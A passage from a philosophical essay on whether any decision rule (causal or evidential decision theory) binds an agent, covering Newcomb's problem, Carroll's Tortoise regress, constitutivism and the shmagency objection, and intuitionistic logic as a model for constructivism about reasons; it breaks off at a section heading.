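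Suppose, for example, that it seems obvious that you should stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma against your exact copy. One possible reason is that your silence is excellent evidence that your copy will be silent too. Another is that you are in some sense the algorithm that both of you run, so you control both choices. DiGiovanni complains that many defenders of functional decision theory seem to accept the second idea because it delivers the verdict they want, when they should first ask whether they really are algorithms. If we treated the Allais debate the same way, "I'd obviously choose A and D" would not count as a reason by itself, and we would have to ask whether certainty, or avoiding regret, is worth giving something up for.

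The case for the opposite practice is that principles can seem compelling until an example shows what is wrong with them. "If an option is better in every state, choose it" sounds undeniable, but it needs a qualification, because a student could use it to argue that he needn't study for his exam. DiGiovanni can reply that the example only helped us notice a reason, namely that studying makes passing more likely. This seems right about the exam, because once we see the reason, we no longer need our verdict about the case.

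The harder case is a verdict that stays firm after we have examined every reason we can think of. People often recognise a bad argument before they can say what is wrong with it, so a firm verdict might be evidence of a reason we haven't yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this possibility, but he wants proof that our verdicts are reliable guides to missing reasons. His demand is reasonable, because we rarely get feedback on puzzles about predictors and copies.

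DiGiovanni doesn't make the same demand of our intuitions about reasons, because he regards those as expressions of what we find acceptable, not as predictions. An opponent could reply that a verdict can also express what she finds acceptable, and that if she isn't trying to detect a normative fact, her commitment about a single case could be as basic as a commitment to a principle. DiGiovanni answers that giving a verdict, by its nature, involves claiming that it rests on something else. This is plausible for someone who thinks of her verdicts that way, but less persuasive for someone who is more certain that she should stay silent than of any principle about evidence or causes, and who doesn't believe that her certainty needs a principle behind it.

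If we stop judging rules by their verdicts, we aren't left with a single rule either. DiGiovanni finds it compelling that we shouldn't choose acts merely because they would be good news. He also finds some appeal in the thought that his copy is guaranteed to do what he does, and he allows that he might end up accepting EDT. Another person could weigh the same two thoughts and reject EDT.

### How far reflection narrows the field

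Reflection narrows the set of candidate rules, but not to one. In experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Herweg and colleagues, most people wanted their preferences to be transitive. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw that they had violated transitivity, they usually changed their choices. But among the clear-cut cases in Herweg and colleagues' experiment, more people rejected transitivity and kept violating it than corrected themselves. Some people may therefore still accept a rule that allows circular preferences after reflecting on it. The evidence also doesn't show that reflection leads people in general to accept independence, so rules that give extra weight to certainty remain candidates alongside expected utility. Specialists haveTthought for decades about whether to judge acts by what they cause or by what they are evidence for, and most favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's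 problem, but they have not reached agreement.

One person's reflection can still settle on a single rule. If she would keep CDT after hearing every argument in any order, then CDT is correct by her own standards. Someone else may find that her answer depends on which argument she heard last. In that case her values and judgements, as they stand, don't pick out one rule, and she could adopt any of several without going against them.

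## What binds an agent to any rule at all?

Suppose a woman's values and judgements support CDT after as much reflection as anyone could want. She can still ask why she should follow CDT. If someone answers that her own values support it, she can ask why she should do what her values support. A realist might hope to end the questioning by pointing to a mind-independent normative fact. Anyone who rejects such facts has to end it another way, perhaps by arguing that she already relies on the rule whenever she reasons, or that she wouldn't be an agent if the rule didn't apply to her.

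### The Tortoise's missing premise

The same questioning can go on for ever in logic. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagines the Tortoise discussing two steps of a proof by Euclid and their conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

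The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant one more claim:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it once Achilles has written it in his notebook. But he points out that getting from A, B and C to Z depends on yet another claim:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D too, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that logic now forces him to. The Tortoise answers that any such logical requirement is worth writing down, so they add E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count, they have written 1,001 steps and have several million to go.

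Any argument from P and "if P then Q" to Q can start this regress. Carroll doesn't explain where Achilles goes wrong, but the mistake seems to be that he keeps supplying premises to someone who won't make an inference. A and B already entail Z, so C doesn't strengthen the argument. More premises don't help someone who won't infer Q from P and "if P then Q", because using them requires the same kind of inference. Anyone who reasons must at some point follow a rule without first accepting a premise about following it.

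### The same regress about ends and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a practical version. Suppose a woman intends to catch the noon train and believes she must set off at eleven to catch it. It is now eleven, and she neither sets off nor gives up on the train. Persuading her to adopt another end, that of taking the necessary means to her ends, wouldn't help. Setting off is necessary for this end too, and her problem is that she doesn't go from having an end to taking the means.

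A decision rule also does not bind an agent who merely values following it, because whatever function ranks her options will weigh that value against her others.

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, uses the regress against a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational. Railton thinks she is asking whether being rational would advance her ends, so she is already reasoning from ends to means. And the regress shows that this way of reasoning can't be just another end, which she could drop if she liked. Ralph Wedgwood suggests that the sceptic can think of this way of reasoning as a capacity instead. She can use a capacity without counting it among her ends, and still want to know why she should use it.

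James Dreier goes further and concludes that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. He starts from the rule that if you desire something and believe that acting in a certain way will get it for you, you ought to act that way (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). Dreier argues that we couldn't give reasons for action to someone who didn't follow this rule, just as Achilles can't give the Tortoise reasons for belief. But a person may need a certain ability in order to respond to reasons without all her reasons being about that ability. For example, we need to make inferences to follow most evidence about triangles or trains, but that evidence isn't about inference. Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's and Dreier's uses of the regress. On his view, instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine having an end with taking the necessary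 means, which would explain why we can't treat it as one more end.

For decision theory, the regress shows that an agent has to apply some rule without deriving it from a further premise. One-boxers and two-boxers both do this. The evidentialist goes straight from her beliefs and desires to taking one box, unlike the Tortoise, who is given premises and draws no conclusion.

The regress is no easier for realists. Korsgaard argues that if it were simply a fact that we ought to take the means to our ends, a sceptic could ask why she should apply that fact to her actions. A further fact, that she ought to apply the first one, would invite the same question. The encyclopedia suggests that a realist could reply that a normative fact *is* a fact about what you must do, so anyone who asks why she should act on it hasn't understood it. This seems a good answer to whether she ought to act on it. But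 an agent who knows a normative fact still has to choose to act on it, and further normative facts won't make that choice for her.

### Wallace's trilemma

Constructivists have a special reason to worry about the authority of rules. A thesis on the subject, *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason*, explains why. For a realist, good reasoning is whatever leads us to the normative truth. For a constructivist, a normative judgement is true *because* it results from reasoning correctly, so she can't define correct reasoning as the kind that reaches the truth. R. Jay Wallace, as Schwartz and Velasco report, thinks this leaves her with three unattractive options:

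- The principles of reasoning follow from the agent's own values. In that case, what follows from her values depends on what she happens to value, and she could escape any conclusion by valuing different principles.
- The principles are normative truths with no further explanation. The constructivist is then a realist about them.
- The principles aren't normative. It is then unclear why anyone should obey them.

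Schwartz and Velasco accept that the principles aren't normative but deny that this is a problem. On their account, Ann ought to buy her calculator simply because her attitudes entail buying it. They reply to three objections that this account leaves something out.

On this account, if Ann ignores the facts about entailment, the norm she violates is "Ann ought to buy a calculator", which the account already explains. She doesn't violate the general principle that if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary, you ought to take that means. Given the account's definition of "ought", that principle is trivially true and nobody can violate it. People violate only particular claims about what they ought to do. A critic might insist that Ann also has to accept that she ought to obey the general principle. The reply, which draws on Carroll, is that she doesn't need this further premise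 about means and ends, just as someone who believes P, where P entails Q, doesn't need a further premise about believing what one's beliefs entail.

This is convincing about the missing premise, but entailment doesn't determine which attitudes a person should keep. If the Tortoise measured the triangle and found one side longer, he would do better to doubt A or B than to accept Z. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2009) describes a man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and then realises he can only get one by stealing it. His plan and belief entail "to steal a ring", but the reasonable thing to do is to give up the plan. Schwartz and Velasco can say that his other plans, such as staying honest, also belong to his standpoint. But then his plans conflict, and he needs a ranking to decide between them.

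Even so, when there is only one way to achieve an end, we can easily see why a non-normative fact should matter to the agent. The encyclopedia describes a later proposal by Brunero along these lines. If the woman at home is right that she must set off at eleven and she doesn't, she will miss the train. Her attitudes together therefore guarantee that either her belief is false or her intention fails, and she can see what is wrong with that without a theory of normativity.

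Rankings don't carry the same guarantee. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who wants to be rich may take both boxes and find the million, or take one box and find nothing, because the predictor is sometimes wrong. Neither choice guarantees that she has a false belief or a failed plan. A causalist will object that taking one box guarantees that she leaves with $1,000 less than she could have had from the boxes as they stood. This is true, and it would defeat a plan to get as much as possible from the boxes as they stand. But an evidentialist plans instead to do what people who end up rich nearly always do. The two sides were already arguing about whether wanting money commits an agent to one of these plans or to neither.

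Carroll's point doesn't help us choose between CDT and EDT, because an agent who uses either theory's ranking function doesn't also need a premise recommending it. "This is how reasoning works" is a sufficient answer when there is only one rule to consider, but two groups of competent people who reason differently can both give it.

### Korsgaard on willing an end

Kant thought that the authority of means-end reasoning needed little explanation. He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason decisively influences what he does. He called this analytic, or true by virtue of what willing is. Willing an end is more than wanting it, since a person can coherently want a BMW without being willing to do the kind of work that would pay for one.

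However, if willing an end *included* willing the means, nobody could fail to will the means to an end she wills, yet people do seem to fail at this. In an example of John Broome's, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can only escape through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard avoids this difficulty by distinguishing making a commitment from keeping it. On her view, to will an end is to commit yourself to bringing it about, and so to taking the means. You can't will an end without making this commitment, but you can make it and then break it. The man on the windowsill breaks a law he gave himself by willing to live, so he can't object that someone else imposed it on him.

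Korsgaard claims that anyone who wills an end must regard it as good in some way. Wallace replies that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good at all. They can pursue such ends efficiently or inefficiently, so means-end reasoning seems to apply where Korsgaard's explanation doesn't. She also argues that people who *always* let timidity, idleness or depression divert them would never really will anything, and so wouldn't exist as agents. But this gives people a reason to avoid constant failure, not to take the means to their ends on every occasion, because a single lapse, even a fatal one, doesn't show that someone was never an agent.

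Korsgaard also argues that the instrumental principle can't stand alone, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt those ends. If she is right, this is a problem for anyone who hopes a decision rule could bind an agent regardless of what the agent values. CDT and EDT both start from the agent's desire for money. On her view, neither could require anything of the agent unless the agent had some reason to pursue money.

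Finlay doubts that there is any requirement here to explain. He thinks a command of reason must pass two tests. It must be possible to violate, since otherwise it can't guide anyone, and it must be something we can reasonably expect of people. If the principle applies to everything we desire, it fails the second test. Someone may value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to require her either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. The principle must therefore apply to something stronger than desire. But the more willing an end involves, the harder it is to see how someone could will it without willing the means. Finlay argues that no version passes both tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think this kind of incoherence is impossible. He would presumably say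 that the singer no longer really intends to live. Korsgaard's distinction between having a commitment and keeping it is meant to leave room for a real violation, but it does so only if we can identify the commitment in someone who does nothing to keep it.

### Agents and shmagents

Constitutivists such as Korsgaard and J. David Velleman derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Velleman, for example, thinks that action by its nature aims at making sense of oneself. In 2006 Enoch raised an objection meant to apply to every theory of this kind, however good its account of agency. Silverstein explains the objection with a chess example in *The Shmagency Question* (2015). A person is playing chess only if they are trying to checkmate their opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should get out, even if advancing the rook is the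 correct move. The correctness of a move matters to her only if she has a reason to be playing.

Enoch thinks agency is similar. He imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to constitute agency. When told that agents must take the means to their ends, the shmagent asks why he should be an agent. A constitutivist can only show that if he has a reason to be an agent, he has a reason to do what agents must do. She can't show that he has a reason to be an agent by describing what agents are like.

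Many constitutivists reply that we can't leave agency the way we can leave a chess game. Korsgaard calls agency our "plight", and others point out that choosing not to act is itself a choice. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. Silverstein gives the example of someone falling from a great height. She can't stop falling, so it makes little sense to ask whether she should be falling, and her inability to stop doesn't show that she should.

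Silverstein adds that agency is easy to escape, at least for a while, by falling asleep. You may have to act in order to stop being an agent, for example by taking a pill, but this doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in your office in order to leave it doesn't trap you there.

Velleman and Luca Ferrero call agency "inescapable" in a subtler sense, arguing that asking for reasons to act is already part of practical reasoning, which only agents do. Velleman distinguishes two versions of the shmagent's question. In the first, an agent asks whether to remain one, as people do when they consider taking a nap, having an anaesthetic or jumping on a grenade. Enoch has suggested that agency's own norm would undermine itself if it ever recommended that we stop being agents. Silverstein finds nothing strange in such a recommendation, since it is often sensible to go to sleep.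 In the second version, someone asks the question from outside agency. Silverstein thinks this makes no sense, because only an agent can ask what her reasons are. If so, the constitutivist leaves no question unanswered.

Enoch can grant that only agents ask for reasons and still deny that this gives the norms of agency their authority. Hille Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father may have had no good reason to become a father and still have strong reason to feed his child.

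The force of the objection depends partly on whether there are mind-independent reasons. When the building is about to collapse, the chess player has a reason to leave that has nothing to do with chess. Enoch believes in reasons that hold whatever anyone's aims are, so he can take the shmagent to be asking about these. Someone who rejects such reasons has no comparable standard by which to judge agency as a whole. She can judge it by an agent's own values, which may favour suspending agency for a while by taking a nap, or conclude that the shmagent's question has no answer. An error theorist will say that this proves her point, since nobody must obey a standard that can't be justified from outside, while a constructivist will reply that she never promised such a justification.

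The thesis on constructivism argues that the same objection defeats Street's version. Her standards are constitutive of valuing, so the corresponding question is why anyone should be a valuer. But Street's standards require very little, and it is hard to imagine who would ask this question, since a creature that valued nothing wouldn't care about the answer.

### Is there a reason to be coherent?

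Someone can also doubt the authority of coherence and still be an agent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She is plainly being irrational. Niko Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?" (2005) asks whether people like her have any reason to avoid such combinations of beliefs.

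If an agent ought to intend whatever he believes is necessary for his ends, he may be required to intend murder. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that the ruler ought to do at least one of three things: give up the intention to stay in power, give up the belief, or form the intention to kill. He can then satisfy the requirement by deciding to give up power.

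But this doesn't tell us what reason he has to satisfy it. Being *disposed* to be coherent may be useful in general, but a reason to have a disposition isn't a reason to act on it every time. Causal decision theorists, for example, think it can be rational to take a pill that makes you a one-boxer but irrational to take one box. It is also unclear what kind of reason there could be to be coherent. Reasons for a belief normally show that it is likely to be true, while reasons for an intention show that acting on it would achieve something, and a reason to be coherent would have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once.

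Jonathan Way points out that intending an end without intending the means wastes effort, because you keep monitoring your progress towards something you won't achieve. Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing yourself and that we have a reason to govern ourselves. These arguments might explain why the woman at home should either set off or forget about the train. But they don't favour either CDT or EDT over the other, because someone who consistently follows either rule wastes no such effort and governs herself well.

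Kolodny himself thinks the authority of coherence is only apparent. On his account, when we tell someone that rationality requires her to do something, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do, and that belief is why the requirement feels binding to her. The encyclopedia includes a case that is difficult for this account. A woman knows that she should give up her intention to kill her boss, but instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to kill him. She has gone against her own view of her reasons, yet her intentions fit together better than before.

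Kolodny's account explains quite well how a decision rule can seem to bind the people who accept it. If a woman believes she has reason to choose acts by their effects, she will feel that she must take both boxes once she sees that CDT selects them. An evidentialist can see the same thing and feel no pressure. An error theorist could accept this explanation, because it assumes only that people have beliefs about reasons, not that reasons exist. Someone who has no view yet about effects and evidence will feel no pressure either way, and she can't learn from the account which belief to adopt.

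### How much could a constitutive standard settle?

Suppose the constitutivists are right that every agent is committed to some means-end coherence. Finlay shows that a defensible version of this principle requires very little. It can't require us to take every means to an end, because there may be dozens. He also thinks it unreasonable to require the best means, whether that is the most efficient, the easiest or the most likely to succeed. If there are several ways to achieve an end, the only necessary means is to take one of them. Thoma's sailor, who wants a good year and must choose between home and a possibly unseaworthy boat, is therefore required only to choose one of the two.

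Finlay admits in a footnote that it may be irrational to take a worse means for no good reason. But a standard of better and worse means is already part of a decision rule. Suppose every agent must take the means most likely to achieve her end. In the Allais choices, someone whose only end is to become a millionaire should then choose A (100% against 99%) and C (11% against 10%). Someone whose only end is to win $5 million should choose B and D, since A and C can't pay that much. Most people would like $1 million but would prefer $5 million, so they have to decide how much probability to give up for the larger prize. The standard doesn't cover that decision, which is where people who maximise expected utility disagree with people who give extra weight to certainty. In *Rational Powers in Action I*, Sergio Tenenbaum lists means-end coherence and the axioms of rational choice as separate candidates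 for principles of rationality, so we can't assume that an agent committed to the first is also committed to the others.

Means-end coherence doesn't settle the choice between CDT and EDT either. Dreier's rule is about what you will get *by* acting in a certain way, and according to the encyclopedia, a means can bring about an end by causing it, being part of it, meeting a precondition for it or preventing something that would have prevented it. Leaving the open box doesn't bring about the million in any of these ways, which suggests that it isn't a means to getting it. But the encyclopedia's precise definition of incoherence doesn't use the word "means". Under that definition, a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it *only if* she intends a certain act, and doesn't intend that act. If the predictor never makes mistakes, an agent who intends to get the million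 but doesn't intend to take one box seems to fit this definition.

Even then, a two-boxer can be coherent if she doesn't intend to get the million. Nozick's two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and intends only to take whatever is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a two-boxer may be coherent even if she does intend to get the million. The encyclopedia discusses someone who believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, but who thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think that she can rationally intend to arrive on time without intending to steal the car. A two-boxer could say something similar about her small chance of finding the million.

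A constitutivist might claim that being an agent also commits one to choosing acts by their effects, and that evidentialists break this commitment as the man on the windowsill breaks his. But his commitment follows from his intention to live, and nothing an evidentialist intends or believes seems to commit her to CDT. Velleman's aim of making sense of oneself doesn't help either, since causalists and evidentialists can both explain to themselves what they are doing.

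Adding content to the standard also makes the shmagency objection harder to answer. Silverstein's reply is plausible if an agent is just someone who can ask for reasons and act on them, because anyone who lacks these abilities isn't asking anything. The reply no longer works if a causalist defines an agent as someone committed to CDT, because the one-boxer can agree that she isn't an agent in that sense and still ask which boxes to take.

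## What does the comparison with intuitionistic and classical mathematics show?

Mathematicians also disagree about which rules to reason by. Most use classical logic, which includes excluded middle, the principle that for every statement P, either P or not-P holds. Intuitionists don't assume this principle, yet their proofs are as rigorous as classical ones. People who reject mind-independent normative facts might likewise be able to reason carefully about what an agent ought to do without assuming that every such question has an answer.

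### Truth and proof

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose nobody has proved or refuted it. A platonist, who thinks numbers exist independently of us, holds that the conjecture is already either true or false, and that it could be true even if nobody ever finds a proof. According to Westerståhl's *Proofs instead of Meaning Explanations*, the typical intuitionist holds roughly that a statement is true if it is provable. She has no grounds yet for calling the conjecture true or for calling it false.

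Intuitionists therefore explain logical words by what would count as a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* gives the standard list:

- A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, together with the information about which one it proves.
- A proof of "if A then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
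- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.
- A proof of "there is an x with property F" consists of a particular x and a proof that it has F.
- A proof of "every x has F" is a method that produces, for any given x, a proof that it has F.

By these standards, a proof of excluded middle would be a general method for proving or refuting any statement, and nobody has one. The principle still holds for statements that we do have a method to prove or refute. For example, both sides accept that a given enormous number is either prime or not. Westerståhl explains that the intuitionist accepts this because a known procedure would eventually settle it, while the platonist regards it as a trivial truth of logic.

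A well-known proof illustrates what the intuitionist objects to. Its conclusion is that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* to the power *b* is rational. Let *c* be √2 to the power √2. Either *c* is rational or it isn't.

- If *c* is rational, let *a* and *b* both be √2.
- If *c* is irrational, let *a* be *c* and *b* be √2. Then *a* to the power *b* is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2.

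A suitable pair exists in either case, but the proof doesn't tell us which pair it is. An intuitionist won't accept "either *c* is rational or it isn't" without a way of finding out which. In this case there is one. *A Dilemma for Mathematical Constructivism* points out that the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, a much deeper result, shows that *c* is irrational, so the second pair works.

Intuitionists would contradict themselves if they denied any instance of excluded middle. Suppose that "P or not-P" were false. P couldn't be true, because then "P or not-P" would be true. So not-P would hold, but that also makes "P or not-P" true, which is a contradiction. This argument is intuitionistically valid, and it proves "not not (P or not-P)". Restall (2024), in *What can we mean?*, therefore calls excluded middle constructively undeniable. A classical mathematician cancels the two negations and gets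 excluded middle itself, but an intuitionist doesn't accept that step, because showing that nobody can refute a statement doesn't prove it.

### Brouwer, Dummett and Bishop

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century on the idea that the mind creates mathematics. In his account, numbers come from our experience of time. Someone who hears two ticks of a clock, and still remembers the first when the second arrives, experiences one thing followed by another. If she ignores everything particular about the ticks, she is left with the number two. Brouwer held that a mathematical truth exists only if a mind has experienced it. His opponent David Hilbert compared giving up the law of excluded middle to denying an astronomer his telescope.

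But mathematicians can believe that numbers depend on minds and still use classical logic. *Semantic and Mathematical Foundations for Intuitionism* (Koss, 2013) gives the example of Richard Dedekind, who called numbers free creations of the human mind and saw no need to reform mathematics. Conversely, Errett Bishop worked without the law of excluded middle and had no interest in what numbers are. He complained in 1967 that Brouwer's system contained traces of idealism and "metaphysical speculation". *Constructive Axiomatics in Spacetime Physics Part II* (2022) describes Bishop's doubts as methodological. He wanted a proof that a number exists to show how to compute it.

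Michael Dummett gave a third argument, which starts from the meanings of logical words and could apply to any subject. As Restall explains it, the rule for introducing a logical word defines the word, and the rule for drawing inferences from it should let us infer no more than the first rule required. For example, we may assert "if A then B" when we can derive B by supposing A, and we may then infer B once we have A. The step from "not not P" to P is harder to justify in this way. Dummett thought that anyone who takes it assumes a reality that already determines whether P is true. He concluded that intuitionistic logic is neutral between realists and anti-realists, while classical logic favours the realist.

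Dummett's argument is controversial. He found classical mathematics unintelligible, but Koss finds it hard to believe that something so successful could be. Cook (2014) argues in *Should Anti-Realists be Anti-Realists About Anti-Realism?* that even the strongest arguments of this kind don't single out intuitionistic logic, because many logics lie between it and classical logic. Restall adds that if we treat assertion and denial as equally basic, Dummett's own rules for the logical words yield classical logic.

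Dedekind's example matters most for decision rules. It shows that someone can believe correctness depends on minds and still accept the law of excluded middle, so a constructivist about reasons needs a further argument to justify changing her logic.

### Rigour without an answer to every question

Intuitionists can prove theorems and find mistakes in each other's proofs without assuming that Goldbach's conjecture is already true or false. Similarly, an anti-realist can show that an agent's plans conflict, or that the agent's values commit her to CDT, without assuming that there is a correct rule for every agent. The anti-realist can also agree with her opponents about a great deal. Classical and intuitionistic mathematicians rarely disagree about what follows from given axioms by given rules of inference, just as one-boxers and two-boxers agree about what each decision rule selects.

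This partly answers Garfinkel's comparison with the atheist who follows debates about the true god. An anti-realist can argue about decision theory to find out whether there is an answer, without assuming that there is one. But the analogy with mathematics doesn't establish what would make an answer correct. For an intuitionist, a proof makes a statement true, and the anti-realist needs something that plays the same role. Constructivists about reasons give that role to what follows from the agent's practical standpoint.

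### An unsettled question in Newcomb's problem

Consider again the agent who wants only money and has no view about whether to choose by effects or by evidence. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, she ought to do what her attitudes entail, and suppose that they entail neither taking both boxes nor not taking both. The following claims then differ in truth value because "not" and "or" occur in different places:

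| Claim | Truth value |
|---|---|
| She ought to take both boxes | False |
| She ought not to take both boxes | False |
| Either she ought to take both boxes or she ought not to | False |
| It is not the case that she ought to take both boxes | True |
| Either she ought to take both boxes or it is not the case that she ought to | True |

Only the last claim is an instance of excluded middle, and it is true. The third claim, that her standpoint requires one thing or the other, looks similar, but logic doesn't guarantee it.

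Classical mathematicians routinely deal with this kind of gap. Euclid's other axioms entail neither his parallel postulate nor its negation, because they hold both in ordinary geometry and in a geometry where the postulate fails. Mathematicians call such a set of axioms incomplete. They still accept excluded middle, since the axioms either entail the postulate or don't. The agent's standpoint is incomplete in the same sense.

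A constructivist who accepts this account can say more than an intuitionist. An intuitionist who can't prove or refute a conjecture isn't entitled to say that it is neither true nor false. But the constructivist can say that there is nothing this agent ought to do about the second box, because it is an ordinary fact that her attitudes don't settle what to do about it.

She might lose this advantage if she were an intuitionist about entailment itself, holding that attitudes entail a conclusion only if someone could derive it. But she would need a separate reason for that view. Harth (2020) observes in *Irresolvable Disagreement, Objectivist Antirealism and Logical Revision* that adopting intuitionistic logic for mathematics doesn't commit anyone to using it to reason *about* mathematics, where people usually reason classically.

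Excluded middle matters to the arithmetic inside a decision rule. Constructive mathematicians won't assert that every real number is either equal to zero or different from zero, a standard example that *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) mentions. Suppose option A pays $100 and option B pays $100 plus a bonus. The bonus is 1/2ⁿ dollars, where *n* is the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, or zero if the conjecture is true. Anyone can calculate the bonus to any number of decimal places by checking enough even numbers.

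Decision theorists usually assume that agents are certain of all mathematical truths. CDT and EDT therefore both select B, and they both select A as well if the bonus is exactly zero. Even if nobody has settled the conjecture, a classical mathematician will say that the rules either select A or don't, while an intuitionist will say that we can't assert this yet. But this difference doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where the two rules disagree and the arithmetic is easy.

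### If truth requires a possible verification

Intuitionistic logic becomes more relevant if a claim about what an agent ought to do can be true only when someone could verify it. Street's test of withstanding scrutiny is compatible with this condition. If the judgements used in the scrutiny are fixed, it has a definite result. But people keep meeting new arguments and revising their views, so scrutiny might never be complete.

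Crispin Wright calls a statement that survives this open-ended scrutiny "superassertible", meaning that somebody could reach a state of information that warrants it, and every improvement of that state would warrant it too. Harth, who applies the idea to morality, counts learning relevant facts and making one's beliefs more coherent as improvements. He can't count getting closer to the moral truth, because he is using superassertibility to explain what moral truth is. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many of our tests can mislead us even under ideal conditions. This seems a serious worry about reflection on Newcomb's problem, where a persuasive argument can lead a person to either answer.

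Wright, in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, uses intuitionistic logic to make sense of disputes in which nobody seems to be at fault. Suppose that Tim Williamson finds stewed rhubarb delicious and Wright doesn't. It is natural to think that they disagree and that neither is mistaken, but a short argument seems to refute this:

1. Suppose that neither of them is mistaken.
2. If rhubarb were delicious, Wright would be mistaken, so it isn't delicious.
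3. But if it isn't delicious, Williamson is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition.

It follows that they can't both be free of error. Wright points out that concluding that one of them is mistaken takes a further step, from "not (not-A and not-B)" to "A or B", which isn't valid in intuitionistic logic. His two reasons for not taking that step are that truths about what is delicious don't seem to be the sort that could be unknowable, and that nothing guarantees that every question of taste has a knowable answer. If we accept both points, we aren't entitled to assume that rhubarb must be either delicious or not.

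A one-boxer and a two-boxer could likewise say that they can't both be right, without saying that one of them is wrong. This is more cautious than saying that neither is wrong, which the argument above rules out. Wright leaves it open whether his treatment of taste extends to ethics.

Harth doubts that it does. He assumes, as Wright does for taste, that if a moral statement is true, someone could know it. Suppose that the most careful thinkers would remain undecided about P forever. Since nobody could know P, P isn't true, so not-P holds. But nobody could know not-P either, so not-not-P holds. This is a contradiction, and every step is intuitionistically valid. Someone who thinks that truth is always knowable can therefore say that a question hasn't been answered, but not that it is unanswerable.

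This is less of a problem for the constructivist, because "she ought not to take both boxes" isn't the negation of "she ought to take both boxes". If no amount of reflection would ever show that one of these claims is true, then that claim is false. If both are false, she is free to take both boxes or not.

Harth's own solution is a logic with three truth values. P is true if it is superassertible, false if not-P is, and indeterminate if neither is. When P is indeterminate, "P or not-P" is indeterminate too. Harth admits that this is counterintuitive, since even "lying is wrong or lying is not wrong" is no longer a logical truth. For decision rules, giving up such truths seems unnecessary, because a constructivist doesn't need a third truth value to describe a standpoint that requires neither choice.

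### Finished and unfinished standpoints

A translation that Kurt Gödel published in 1933 shows more exactly when a constructivist would have a reason to drop excluded middle. It turns statements of intuitionistic logic into statements of S4, a classical logic with an extra symbol, □, pronounced "box". Here we can read □P as "reflection has established P, and no further reflection will overturn it". The translation turns P into □P and "not P" into □ not □P, which means that reflection will never establish P from here on. Excluded middle becomes:

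□P or □ not □P

Logicians test such formulas on diagrams of states, in which □P is true at a state if P is true there and at every state reachable from it. In S4, any state reachable from a reachable state is also reachable, but the starting state may not be reachable from the states it leads to.

Let P be "she ought to take both boxes", and suppose that the agent starts with no view. Further reflection might lead her to settle on CDT, to settle on EDT, or to see that she will never prefer either. Assume that these three end states are permanent and that P is true only in the first. Then:

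| State | □P | □ not □P | Excluded middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view yet | False | False | Fails |
| Settled on CDT | True | False | Holds |
| Settled on EDT | False | True | Holds |
| Permanently without a preference | False | True | Holds |

Excluded middle fails only at the start, when reflection hasn't established P but still might. Once it is certain that she will never have a preference, "not P" holds in the intuitionist's sense, and nothing is indeterminate.

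The logic S5 adds the requirement that if □P is false, then □ not □P is true. In diagrams for S5, connected states are all reachable from one another, so if □P is false at one, it is false at all of them. The translated form of excluded middle is therefore always true. This makes S5 suitable for a finished standpoint, where everything that will ever follow already follows, while S4 suits a standpoint that the agent is still working out.

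On Schwartz and Velasco's account, what an agent ought to do depends on the attitudes she has now. Her standpoint may be incomplete, but her attitudes are fixed at any given moment, so Schwartz and Velasco have no reason to give up the law of excluded middle. A constructivist who thinks the scrutiny Street describes is open-ended does have a reason to give it up.

A constructivist also has to decide whether truth requires that reflection has already established a claim or only that it could. Superassertibility requires only that some reachable state would establish the claim for good. The agent who has no view yet could settle on CDT, which would establish "she ought to take both boxes", or on EDT, which would establish "she ought to take only one box". Both claims are therefore superassertible, but they can't both be true. Harth quotes Wright's worry that superassertibility might turn out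 to be "relative to a starting point", and in this case it also depends on the path. A constructivist can avoid the contradiction only by showing that all the paths lead to the same view, or by making truth relative to the path the agent actually takes.

### Speaking like a realist

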